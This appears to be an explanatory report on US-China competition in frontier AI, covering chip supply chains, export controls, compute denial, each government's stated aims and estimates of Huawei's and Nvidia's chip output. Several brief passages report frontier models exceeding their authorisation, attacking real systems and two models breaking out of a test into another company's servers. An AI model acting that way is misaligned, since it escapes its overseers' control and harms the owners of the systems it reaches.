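# US-China competition in frontier AI, and whether denying chips and data centres can slow a rival

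## Why computing power matters in the contest, and the ways to deny it

The United States and China are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Private companies do most of the work, but governments now see the outcome as a matter of national power. The contest depends heavily on compute, the processing capacity needed to train, test and run AI models. Compute comes from specialised chips in large data centres. Only a handful of companies can make those chips, so one state can try to keep them from another. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and some strategists now discuss harsher measures, up to missile strikes on data centres.

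States consider such measures because of what more advanced systems might do. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match skilled humans at nearly all mental work, and superintelligence would be far more capable than humans at nearly all of it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a state that alone had superintelligence might overwhelm its rivals as the conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs. A government can doubt this comparison and still care who develops superintelligence first, but the more it believes the comparison, the more drastic the measures it will consider proportionate.

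### What developers do with compute

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Most are now large language models, the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants. Developers train a model by using chips to process an enormous body of text and other data, adjusting the numbers inside the model until it captures the patterns in that data. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) puts a recent frontier training run at about 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. If every person on Earth did one operation a second, they would need about 400 million years to finish. Developers spread the work over hundreds of thousands of chips.

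The final training run accounts for a small part of what a developer spends on computing power for research. Before it starts, researchers test ideas at smaller scale, generate artificial training data and train models that the company never releases. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated the final runs' share at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, and compared it with an earlier estimate for OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT. MiniMax and Z.ai had disclosed their research compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, and Denain and Wu estimated the cost of their final runs largely from public details of each model. Final runs took 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. Experiments tend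 to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so they probably account for a smaller share of the actual arithmetic than of the spending.

Once a model is ready, compute goes to inference, the work of answering users. One response takes about 100 trillion operations, and OpenAI serves around a billion people. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and $2.7 billion on inference that year.

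A country short of chips can therefore still train a large model if it puts much of its computing power into one run, but this leaves less for experiments and for serving users. How much the lost experiments matter depends on whether the country is leading or following. Denain and Wu point out that if most spending goes on exploration, a competitor who learns from the leaders what works could reproduce the result for a fraction of the cost. A follower should then spend a larger share on final training runs. MiniMax's figure fits this prediction but Z.ai's does not, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

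Governments that want to slow a rival have focused on compute because the alternatives are hard to restrict. Ideas spread through papers, conversation and the outputs of models. *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that compute is much easier to control because it is physical and has a narrow, specialised supply chain. CNAS also expects an advantage in compute to grow over time, since the country with more of it can run more of the experiments that lead to the next advance. That forecast holds only if developers in the other country cannot easily obtain the results.

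### From chip design to electricity

The first step in making an AI chip is designing it, and the largest designer is Nvidia, an American company. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) estimates that Nvidia's chips made up over 66% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Google, Amazon and AMD, also American, design their own chips, as does Huawei in China.

Most chip designers do not make their own chips. They send their designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others. TSMC, whose plants are mostly in Taiwan, makes nearly all leading AI chips. The US share of the world's fabrication capacity for chips of all kinds fell from around 37% in 1990 to about 10% in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act*. TSMC is now building plants in Arizona, Japan and Germany. China's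 leading foundry is SMIC.

A foundry prints circuits onto silicon with lithography machines, which use light to draw the pattern. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that produce it. The United States and its allies restrict their export to China, so SMIC uses older machines. It can print finer patterns with them by exposing the same layer several times, but each added step raises costs and lowers output. In a comparison of Huawei with Nvidia, Epoch AI expects SMIC to fit about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC does through 2030.

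The processor also needs a fast supply of data, which in most leading designs comes from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most of the world's HBM. CXMT, China's largest memory manufacturer, has begun to produce HBM, but the quantity it makes is still the tightest limit on Huawei's output in 2026.

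Packaging joins the processor to the HBM stacks. TSMC's method, CoWoS, places them side by side on a thin slice of silicon with very dense wiring, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer* describes. TSMC controls nearly all of this packaging capacity too. Epoch AI found that the four big American designers used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM in 2025, by value, but only about 12% of its advanced processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating. Memory and packaging were the scarce inputs that year. A country that obtains processors without the memory to match cannot make many AI chips from them. Huawei's best chip of 2025 contained processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea, and the company depended on foreign parts that it had stockpiled or smuggled.

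The finished chips go into a data centre, a building or campus with the networks and cooling to run them together. OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, will cost $32 billion and need enough electricity for the population of Seattle, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. No single country controls this step, because any state with money, land and electricity can build a data centre if someone will sell it the chips.

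The last input is electricity, which a rival cannot embargo because each country generates its own. One chip draws around 1,000 watts, and Ostrovsky notes that less than half the power entering an AI data centre reaches the chips, and much of the rest goes to cooling. Supply still limits the size of a single site. The largest American power plant can generate around 7 gigawatts, and on present trends a frontier training run could need 10 by the end of the decade. Ostrovsky expects companies to get round this by linking several data centres with fibre-optic cable, which would also give an attacker more targets.

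### How to count it

Chips differ so much in computing power that simply counting them is misleading. Analysts instead use the H100-equivalent, which expresses a chip's peak arithmetic speed as a multiple of that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many operations a second as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit leaves out memory, networking and software. Huawei's Ascend 950DT counts as roughly half an H100, although it moves data to and from memory about as fast. However, Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, and its chips probably deliver a smaller share of their peak speed in use.

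A country's installed base is all the AI chips it has in use at a given time. In most industries the installed base is far larger than a year's supply, but in AI chips it is not. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's accumulated AI compute at more than 15 million H100-equivalents by about the start of 2026, and Epoch AI's comparison of Nvidia and Huawei puts Nvidia's shipments during 2026 alone at 23 million. Countries that can buy from Nvidia can therefore replace old or lost chips quickly. China mostly can't buy from Nvidia, and Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

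Better methods also let a developer get more out of the chips it already has. Researchers measure this as effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better algorithms (and, in practice, better data). Suppose a developer has 100,000 H100-equivalents. A year later, trade controls and breakdowns have left it with 50,000, but improved methods make each one three times as productive. Its effective compute is 3 × 50,000 = 150,000, so it can train a better model than it could the year before with half the hardware. A competitor that kept its 100,000 and made the same improvements would have 300,000, so the shortage leaves the first developer well behind but still improving.

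The threefold gain is close to a figure CNAS cites, that the compute needed for a given level of capability halves every eight months. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with a range from twofold to fiftyfold, and calls the evidence shoddy. The spread matters for anyone planning to deny compute, because better methods make up for the loss of half a developer's chips in twelve months if the gain is twofold a year, but in under four months if it is tenfold.

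Those sums understate the disadvantage of having few chips, because researchers also need chips to find better methods, and some improvements help mainly at large scale. In one experiment that Epoch AI discusses, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. A developer confined to small training runs would have gained much less from the same idea.

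### The forms of denial

Compute denial means any attempt to keep a rival from having or using compute, whether by trade rules, sabotage or force. The most familiar form is blocking chip sales, which slows the growth of the rival's stock of chips but does not affect the chips it already has.

Blocking the tools and parts for making chips is meant to keep a country that cannot buy advanced chips from making its own. The first American controls on chipmaking equipment for China came in 2019, three years before the broad controls on chips. The effect of such controls builds up over years, as SMIC's position shows. Restrictions on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) also serve this purpose, but they can take effect sooner, once stockpiles run out.

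A government can also block remote access, in which a customer uses chips over a network without possessing them. This practice is common. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware from cloud companies, and a Chinese developer can likewise rent chips in a third country without bringing them into China. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) therefore caution in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that a system's location does not necessarily determine who uses it.

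States can also go beyond trade rules and use hostile acts to deny a rival computing power. Covert sabotage is hidden interference with a project, such as by an insider; Hendrycks and colleagues include operations that degrade a training run. A cyberattack reaches the data centre through its computer systems. Either may leave the chips intact, so that the rival loses only the time it takes to find and repair the fault. A kinetic strike is a physical attack, such as with missiles or drones. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, discusses strikes on both compute and the energy infrastructure that supports it. Chip factories are another possible target. A strike on a data centre destroys chips the rival already has, which trade rules cannot do, but the rival can start to rebuild unless its supply of new chips is also stopped. A strike between nuclear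 powers also carries a risk of war that export controls do not.

### Delay, prevention and deterrence

Denying a rival computing power could delay its AI programme, so that it reaches the same capability later, or prevent it from ever reaching that capability. Policy debates often confuse the two. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI*, a simulation of attacks on compute, concludes that even extensive strikes would cause a delay of a few years, because new chips arrive and algorithms improve. Prevention would require the attacker to keep up the pressure indefinitely, or the rival to give up. A delay may still be worthwhile. A year could decide who builds superintelligence first or give researchers time to make it safer, though it could also go unused.

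A state may also hope that the threat of denial will be enough to deter a rival. Writers on deterrence use "denial" in a narrower sense. Deterrence by denial convinces an adversary that its effort will probably fail. Swan, in *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity*, compares this to securing a car so that thieves look for an easier one. Deterrence by punishment convinces the adversary that it will lose more than it gains even if the effort succeeds. *Modeling Deterrence by Denial and by Punishment* (Nakao, 2019) presents a formal model in which a defender divides its resources between disrupting the aggressor's forces, which makes the aggression less likely to work, and damaging things the aggressor's civilians value, which increases the aggressor's losses.

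Nuclear deterrence between the superpowers rested mainly on punishment. Retaliation would have ruined the attacker, though it would not have saved the victim's cities. Hendrycks and colleagues use this as the model for their proposal that rivals deter each other from racing to superintelligence by threatening sabotage. But sabotage hits the AI project itself, so the threat works largely by denial, and its strength depends on how far sabotage would set the project back. A government has a strong reason not to start a project it expects to lose for good, but if it expects to lose only eighteen months, it may start anyway and build in more places.

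Forms of denial differ as widely in their drawbacks as in their effects. Companies subject to export controls lose sales, and CNAS warns that heavy reliance on restriction can alienate allies and encourage other countries to build their own supply chains. An attack could lead to retaliation in kind or to war. Judging any form of denial therefore means weighing how much it slows a rival, and for how long, against the harm to the state that uses it.

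## What official documents and company statements say about each side's aims

The case for slowing China assumes that China is trying to build AGI. If its leaders mainly want AI in factories and hospitals, chip restrictions would mostly slow ordinary economic uses. Published documents describe no Chinese state programme to build AGI, though several Chinese companies say they intend to build it. The US government says it is in a race, but American officials disagree about what winning would mean.

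### Chinese state plans

American alarm about China's intentions dates from 2017, when the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Later plans are mostly about using the technology. The most comprehensive of them, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in Transformer, an online publication about AI policy. The initiative aims to spread AI through industry, and its most urgent concerns are economic growth and demographic problems. The State Council's 2025 guideline for the initiative calls for adoption of AI devices and agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

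The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, comes closer to making AGI an aim. In it, the government says it will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer reads this cautious wording as a sign that Beijing has not committed to any one approach. The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, translates more literally as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so an English translation that says "AGI" can make a Chinese document sound more ambitious than intended.

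The state also pays for self-reliance in chips. In May 2024 the finance ministry and the big state banks set up the third phase of a national chip investment fund, with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). This is weak evidence that China is pursuing AGI, since a country cut off from foreign suppliers would want its own chips whatever it meant to do with them. An order to pool computing power would be stronger evidence, because a government that was short of chips and wanted AGI badly would probably take them from other users for its own training runs. Transformer found no concerted move to do so.

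Chinese officials and state researchers also write a good deal about safety rules. Hu Naying works on AI safety at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute. The institute found in its own tests that some frontier models, under certain conditions, exceeded their authorisation and attacked real systems. In Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *AI越界警示* (新华每日电讯, 2026), Hu wrote that China has safety assessments and technical standards, but that its methods for testing models during development, judging dangerous autonomous abilities and monitoring models after release are still immature. Hu proposed independent tests before the release of highly autonomous models and fresh tests after major updates, but did not suggest halting development in the article.

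### Chinese laboratories

The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI (known abroad as Z.ai) and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Some companies now also talk about recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) describes Chinese developers as trying to close a gap with Anthropic, which said its Mythos model was edging closer to recursive self-improvement.

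China therefore has AGI projects that a shortage of chips could slow, but they belong to companies and appear to be much smaller than the American ones. Zhipu had raised around $2 billion from investors, including through its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. This comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because Alibaba and Tencent can pay for research with money from their other businesses.

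Chinese researchers also disagree about how to reach AGI. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that ever larger language models will get there. He and Andrew Yao, the only Turing Award winner in China, think that true AGI must be able to act in the physical world. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that Chinese laboratories would be unwise to rely entirely on scale because they have fewer advanced chips and less capital. If Ng is right, the laboratories' modest spending is partly a result of the shortage they complain about, and is therefore a poor guide to what they would do with more chips.

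### The *Qiushi* essay and the fear of losing control

On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance") by Qing Yuan (青原, 2026). Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and warned that in an "intelligence explosion", a rapid cycle in which AI improves itself, systems might develop goals at odds with human expectations and could even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk in an outlet this authoritative. Eleven days later the journal's website ran a shorter version, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (求是网, 2026), with the warning unchanged.

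The warning takes up one sentence of a long essay, and Qing Yuan does not propose slowing down. The essay recommends firm safety limits, but also giving industry room to experiment and making full use of AI in the economy. It accuses "certain countries" of splitting the world's AI supply chain with repeated export controls, and blames such conduct for a loss of trust that blocks joint work on military AI and risk assessment. It suggests starting with cooperation on less sensitive matters, such as disaster relief and public health. jacquesthibs notes that some readers may take the essay as the journal's view rather than a change of policy, and that some Chinese readers understand the phrase for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of progress.

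Still, the essay fits with what senior Chinese officials have said. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping called for China and other countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". In 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations wanted humans to be able "to press the stop button at critical moments". *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects these and similar statements. It was published by MIRI, an American research institute that warns of extinction from superintelligence. MIRI chose the statements to show that China is willing to coordinate, so they are not a balanced sample.

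None of this rules out a race, because a government can fear a technology and still pursue it. In *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), Zhong Yan (钟言, 2026) called loss of control a real risk, but argued that the answer was to govern AI faster while developing it, never to refuse to develop it. The article appeared on *Qiushi*'s website in July, after two OpenAI models had broken out of a test and into another company's servers.

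### American statements

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission made the clearest American call for a race, recommending a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Congress created the commission only to advise it, so the recommendation shows what some influential people wanted, not what the government did. The Biden administration had already adopted part of this reasoning. According to Transformer, officials in the administration believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain lasting dominance, and that the way to stop China was to restrict its access to chips.

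The Trump administration kept the language of a race but changed what winning meant. The first line of its 2025 AI Action Plan describes the United States as "in a race to achieve global dominance in AI". The plan's measures include removing regulation, building infrastructure faster and spreading American technology as widely as possible. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said that winning meant "the world runs on the American technology stack". His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". Phenomenal World (2025) identifies the export of American chips and models as the administration's new priority. Under Sacks's definition of winning, selling a chip to China can count as a gain, whereas the Biden administration would have counted it as a loss.

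President Trump's statements on AI became less belligerent during 2026. In September he told the United Nations that American documents would now call AI "super intelligence", according to Stan's *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (2026). The new name covers all AI, so it does not commit the government to building superintelligence in the usual sense. On 26 September, just after a summit with Xi, Trump refused to put "brakes" on AI. He said "We're leading China by a lot" and preferred not to cooperate while ahead, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). Yet ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed the same day to set up a formal dialogue on AI. On 20 November, after meeting Xi again, Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails".

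Company heads have been no more consistent. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote in favour of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". By late September the heads of some of the largest American technology companies were agreeing with lawmakers that AI development should slow down, and Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia had signed a voluntary safety agreement with the White House. The American companies are trying to build AGI, but they differ on what they want from their government and how fast they want to go, and their positions change from month to month.

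### Three readings of the race

Many American strategists hold that both states are racing to AGI. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection from the RAND Corporation and the University of Pennsylvania, expect that race to intensify as AGI gets closer. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two "barely controlled" races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers, and says that only money and physical limits hold either back. If he is right, limiting compute is one of the few ways to slow the contest. But these writers do not all mean the same thing by a race. The collection's editors set no common definition, and they mention another article that counts five separate races between the two countries. They also write "if there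 is a nation-state AGI race", which leaves open whether the states are taking part.

Other specialists think American companies are racing to build AGI while China races to apply AI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution describes Chinese developers as "racing along other axes of progress: efficiency, adoption, and physical integration". Sheehan argues that the Communist Party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals over the next five years. This view fits the Chinese state's plans better than the first reading, but it fits Zhipu's talk of self-training models less well. It may also overstate the contrast between the governments, since the Trump administration's plan is largely about adoption too. If this view is right, chip restrictions would still matter because applying AI takes a lot of compute, but much of the activity they slowed would be commercial.

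Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI policy at Cambridge, calls the race to superintelligence a "dangerous fiction" and says the story that China is in such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". An article in Transformer by one of his co-authors gives examples of how companies have used that story. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money; one official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 a campaign paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would let China take the lead. OpenAI's submission on the AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* similarly describes the idea of an arms race as a critical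 asset that wins American AI companies state support.

These examples show that companies profit from the story of a contest with China, which is a reason to distrust what they say about it, but they don't show that the story is false. Companies have also used it to argue for opposite policies, Anthropic for tighter chip controls and Nvidia for looser ones. The Chinese state's own plans have little to do with AGI, which is better evidence for Ó hÉigeartaigh's view.

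In October 2026, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung weighed much of this evidence in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* and concluded that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They see neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race. They also doubt that the United States has raced consistently, because it has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by allowing some sales of Nvidia's H200. This argument is weaker, because an administration that defines winning as selling American technology could loosen controls and still believe it was racing.

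### Secret programmes and changes of mind

Published plans are good evidence of what a government has told its ministries and companies to do, but much weaker evidence of what its leaders want. Rendall and colleagues therefore limit their judgment to how China talks and behaves "at any rate in public". No public document mentioned the Manhattan Project until after the first bomb fell on Japan. China could also have a secret programme, but if it relied on large-scale training, it would need huge numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity, which are harder to hide than the decision to start it.

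Leaders also change their minds. Trump went from refusing cooperation to announcing joint guardrails in eight weeks, and Beijing could move as quickly in the other direction. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if people come to believe there is a race. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports a similar worry among contributors to a Cambridge essay collection, who think the accuracy of the idea matters less than its potential to cause a race. There is a little evidence that this has begun. At a meeting in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the opening line of the AI Action Plan had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures. A government that wrongly thinks its rival is close to a decisive advantage may also consider attacking first.

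If the Chinese government changed course, it could build on the researchers and models that Zhipu, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent already have. It could order the companies to work together and give them priority access to the country's chips. How far such a project could get would depend on how many chips China had.

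## How many chips and data centres each side has

China has somewhere between 10% and 14% of the world's AI compute, and the United States has about 70%. Researchers estimate these shares from indirect evidence because most companies do not say how many AI chips they own or where they keep them. An estimate for a single site or supply route can be wrong by a factor of two or more, but the American lead is too large for errors of that size to reverse.

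### Counting from outside

Production models estimate chip output from what factories can make. For Huawei, the inputs include how many silicon wafers Chinese memory makers devote to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) each month, what share of the resulting memory works, and how much HBM each chip needs. Errors in these inputs compound. In its study of Huawei, Epoch AI assumes that the memory maker CXMT reaches each year's planned capacity only in December, and that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip. Together, these two assumptions cut the estimate of what Huawei can make from Chinese HBM in 2026 by three quarters.

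Sales figures are more reliable when the seller is a listed company. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* draws on earnings reports, analysts' estimates and press reports. Purchases from Nvidia and AMD are well documented, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's legal purchases of foreign chips within a fairly narrow range, 395,000 to 570,000 H100-equivalents. Outsiders know much less about Huawei's sales. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, July 2025) relied on reports that Huawei had made 200,000 Ascend 910B chips in 2024. Six weeks later, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, put 2024 shipments of all Ascend chips at 507,000.

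Customs records help track advanced AI chips because nearly all of them pass through Taiwan for packaging. But customs codes don't separate AI servers from ordinary ones, and Taiwan records the country it ships to, while China records the country where the goods were made. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) found in *No Red Flags* that the value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports sending there. They think restricted AI chips explain much of the difference, but some of it comes from ordinary servers that travelled through a third country.

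Satellite images show data centres and their cooling units. AI chips give off so much heat that most operators put large units on the roof or beside the building. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers count the units and measure their fans, estimate how much heat they can remove, and convert this into the electrical power available for computing. Dividing that power by the amount each chip and its share of the server need gives the number of chips. For a Google building in Omaha, the model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that the model could be out by a factor of two in either direction, though Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4. Mistaking one kind of cooler for another can cause larger errors. When Epoch AI's researchers did this at a Microsoft site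 in Wisconsin, they got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

Even with a perfect estimate of a data centre's power, analysts must infer which chips it contains and who uses them. They also have to find the data centre first. Epoch AI's database covers about 46% of the world's AI compute, with a range of 30% to 79%.

In the United States, permit applications for backup diesel generators help analysts estimate a data centre's power capacity. Many local governments publish these applications, which list the number of generators planned and their power. Companies often buy enough backup for the whole site, but they increasingly buy less at the largest sites, and building plans change. The best estimates combine several kinds of evidence. For the Stargate site in Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts per building. Analysts have less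 evidence about sites in China. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese AI clusters as lower bounds because they cover only verified systems.

### Huawei's output against Nvidia's

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. In computing power, that is 880,000 H100-equivalents against 23 million. The gap comes from both the number of chips and their strength:

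- Nvidia makes 5.9 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 3.9 times as many chips.
- Nvidia's average chip equals 23 ÷ 5.9 ≈ 3.9 H100s, and Huawei's equals 0.88 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 0.59, so Nvidia's is about 6.6 times as powerful.
- Multiplying the two gives 3.9 × 6.6 ≈ 26.

Huawei's output is therefore a little under 4% of Nvidia's, and would be only 6% even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals. The total of 1.5 million chips agrees with a *Wall Street Journal* report of what Huawei expects to ship. Epoch AI is less sure of the mix of chip types, which it worked out from the memory available for each.

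| Huawei chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower non-HBM memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM stockpiled or smuggled earlier |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Newly smuggled HBM |

The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* describes an even wider gap. Even if Huawei increased production a hundredfold by 2027, its output would still be less than half of Nvidia's. This seems inconsistent with Epoch AI's figures, by which a hundred times Huawei's 2026 output would be 88 million H100-equivalents, close to what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. The Council may have started from a lower estimate of Huawei's output.

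Neither company's output is a national total. Google and Amazon add a great deal to the American side, and Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and others add a smaller amount to the Chinese side.

### Why memory is the bottleneck

Huawei can get enough processors, but not enough HBM to go with them. Patel and colleagues, who rate Chinese manufacturing more highly than most, conservatively estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 80,000 by 2027. If SMIC used all of this capacity for Ascend processors, it could make tens of millions a year. Huawei is also building its own factories, which together could produce more than SMIC.

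Patel and colleagues still expected Huawei's production to fall from 805,000 chips to about 300,000 in 2026, because China would run out of foreign HBM. They thought production could exceed 5 million if Huawei had enough memory for every processor. SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI therefore agree that memory limits Huawei's output. But if SemiAnalysis is right about the factories, that output could rise very quickly once Huawei found more memory.

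Until 2026 Huawei relied on a stockpile of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese companies had obtained about 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910C chips. Samsung shipped 7 million of those stacks in one month, after the United States announced controls on HBM in December 2024 and before it enforced them. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up what is left during 2026.

Huawei has also designed a chip, the Ascend 950PR, that uses slower memory instead of HBM. It is meant for prefill, the stage in which an AI model processes a user's request, which takes a lot of arithmetic. In the next stage, decode, the model produces its answer piece by piece, and the chip has to read the model's numbers from memory again for each piece. Using the 950PR for prefill lets Huawei save its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which is better suited to decode. Patel and colleagues had judged slower memory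 unsuitable for leading models. The 950PR now makes up half of Huawei's expected output and is the main reason Epoch AI's total is so far above Patel and colleagues' forecast.

Epoch AI separates the effect of memory from the effect of chip design by estimating what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so its total output of computing power is nearly 200 times as large. By 2028 China's CXMT should be devoting 100,000 wafers a month to HBM, up from 30,000 at the end of 2026. Nvidia would then have 11 times as much HBM but get about 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so its output would still be about 100 times as large. Memory and chip performance would then contribute about equally to the gap, and producing more memory in China would not reduce the difference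 in chip performance.

Huawei would make around 1 million H100-equivalents from Chinese HBM in 2028, about 1% of Nvidia's output. The ninefold figure is the least certain part of this calculation, because it depends on an Nvidia chip that could have from 192 gigabytes to a terabyte of memory. Even at the extremes of its estimates, Epoch AI finds that Nvidia would make more than 20 times as much as Huawei.

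### Huawei's plans to 2030

Huawei plans to double the performance of its chips with the Ascend 960 in 2027 and again with the 970 in 2028. In September 2026 it presented a faster version of this roadmap, as Somala and Bye (2026) report in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* SMIC's next process will fit only about 20% more transistors into a given area, so most of the gain has to come from larger pieces of silicon and more of them in each package. Larger pieces are more likely to contain a defect, and a faulty package wastes everything in it. Nvidia is enlarging its packages too, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei in performance per chip to grow from about 7 times to 17.5 times in 2027. The Ascend 970 would come close to the peak speed of Nvidia's B200 four years after the B200 appeared.

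For the longer term, Huawei is relying on LogicFolding, a method of stacking processor circuits that would let it fit more transistors in the same area without the lithography machines it cannot buy. It is starting with phone chips, which are small and run cool. In an example from Epoch AI, if 70% of phone-sized dies work, about half of all two-layer stacks will have two good dies (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). At the same defect rate, only 12% of large AI dies would work, and only about 1% of stacks would have two good dies. Testing dies before joining them would avoid some of this waste, but the stacks also have to be cooled and supplied with power.

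Most of the equipment for joining two layers is outside American export controls, which makes the plan more plausible. But Huawei does not expect to use LogicFolding in an Ascend chip until 2030, and Nvidia plans to stack denser circuits in 2028.

Huawei's chip output could change more than the performance of its chips. Epoch AI roughly calculates that, in an optimistic scenario, Chinese memory makers would raise HBM production eighteenfold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030, and Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That output would be only about a seventh of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028, but about as much AI compute as the whole world had at the start of 2026. Huawei could therefore remain far behind Nvidia and still supply China with enough chips for very large projects.

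### Memory bandwidth and linked systems

The H100-equivalent measures arithmetic speed, which is Huawei's weakest point. The gap is smaller in memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip moves data to and from its memory. If Huawei uses only Chinese HBM, Nvidia's 2026 output is 71 times Huawei's by bandwidth and nearly 200 times by arithmetic speed. In 2028 the ratios are 32 and 100. Huawei may match Nvidia in bandwidth per dollar if its 950DT chip costs about $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes.

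Bandwidth matters most when a model is generating answers, so the usual unit, the H100-equivalent, understates China's ability to serve users more than its ability to train models. For example, China bought about 1.5 million H20s, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. These count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, although ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 at inference.

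Blablová and Rahman noted in 2025 that bandwidth was improving faster in Chinese chips than in foreign ones, and that Chinese chips could catch up within a chip generation if this trend continued. The trend has not continued. Nvidia's new Rubin chip has a bandwidth of 22 terabytes a second, compared with 4 for Huawei's Ascend 950DT.

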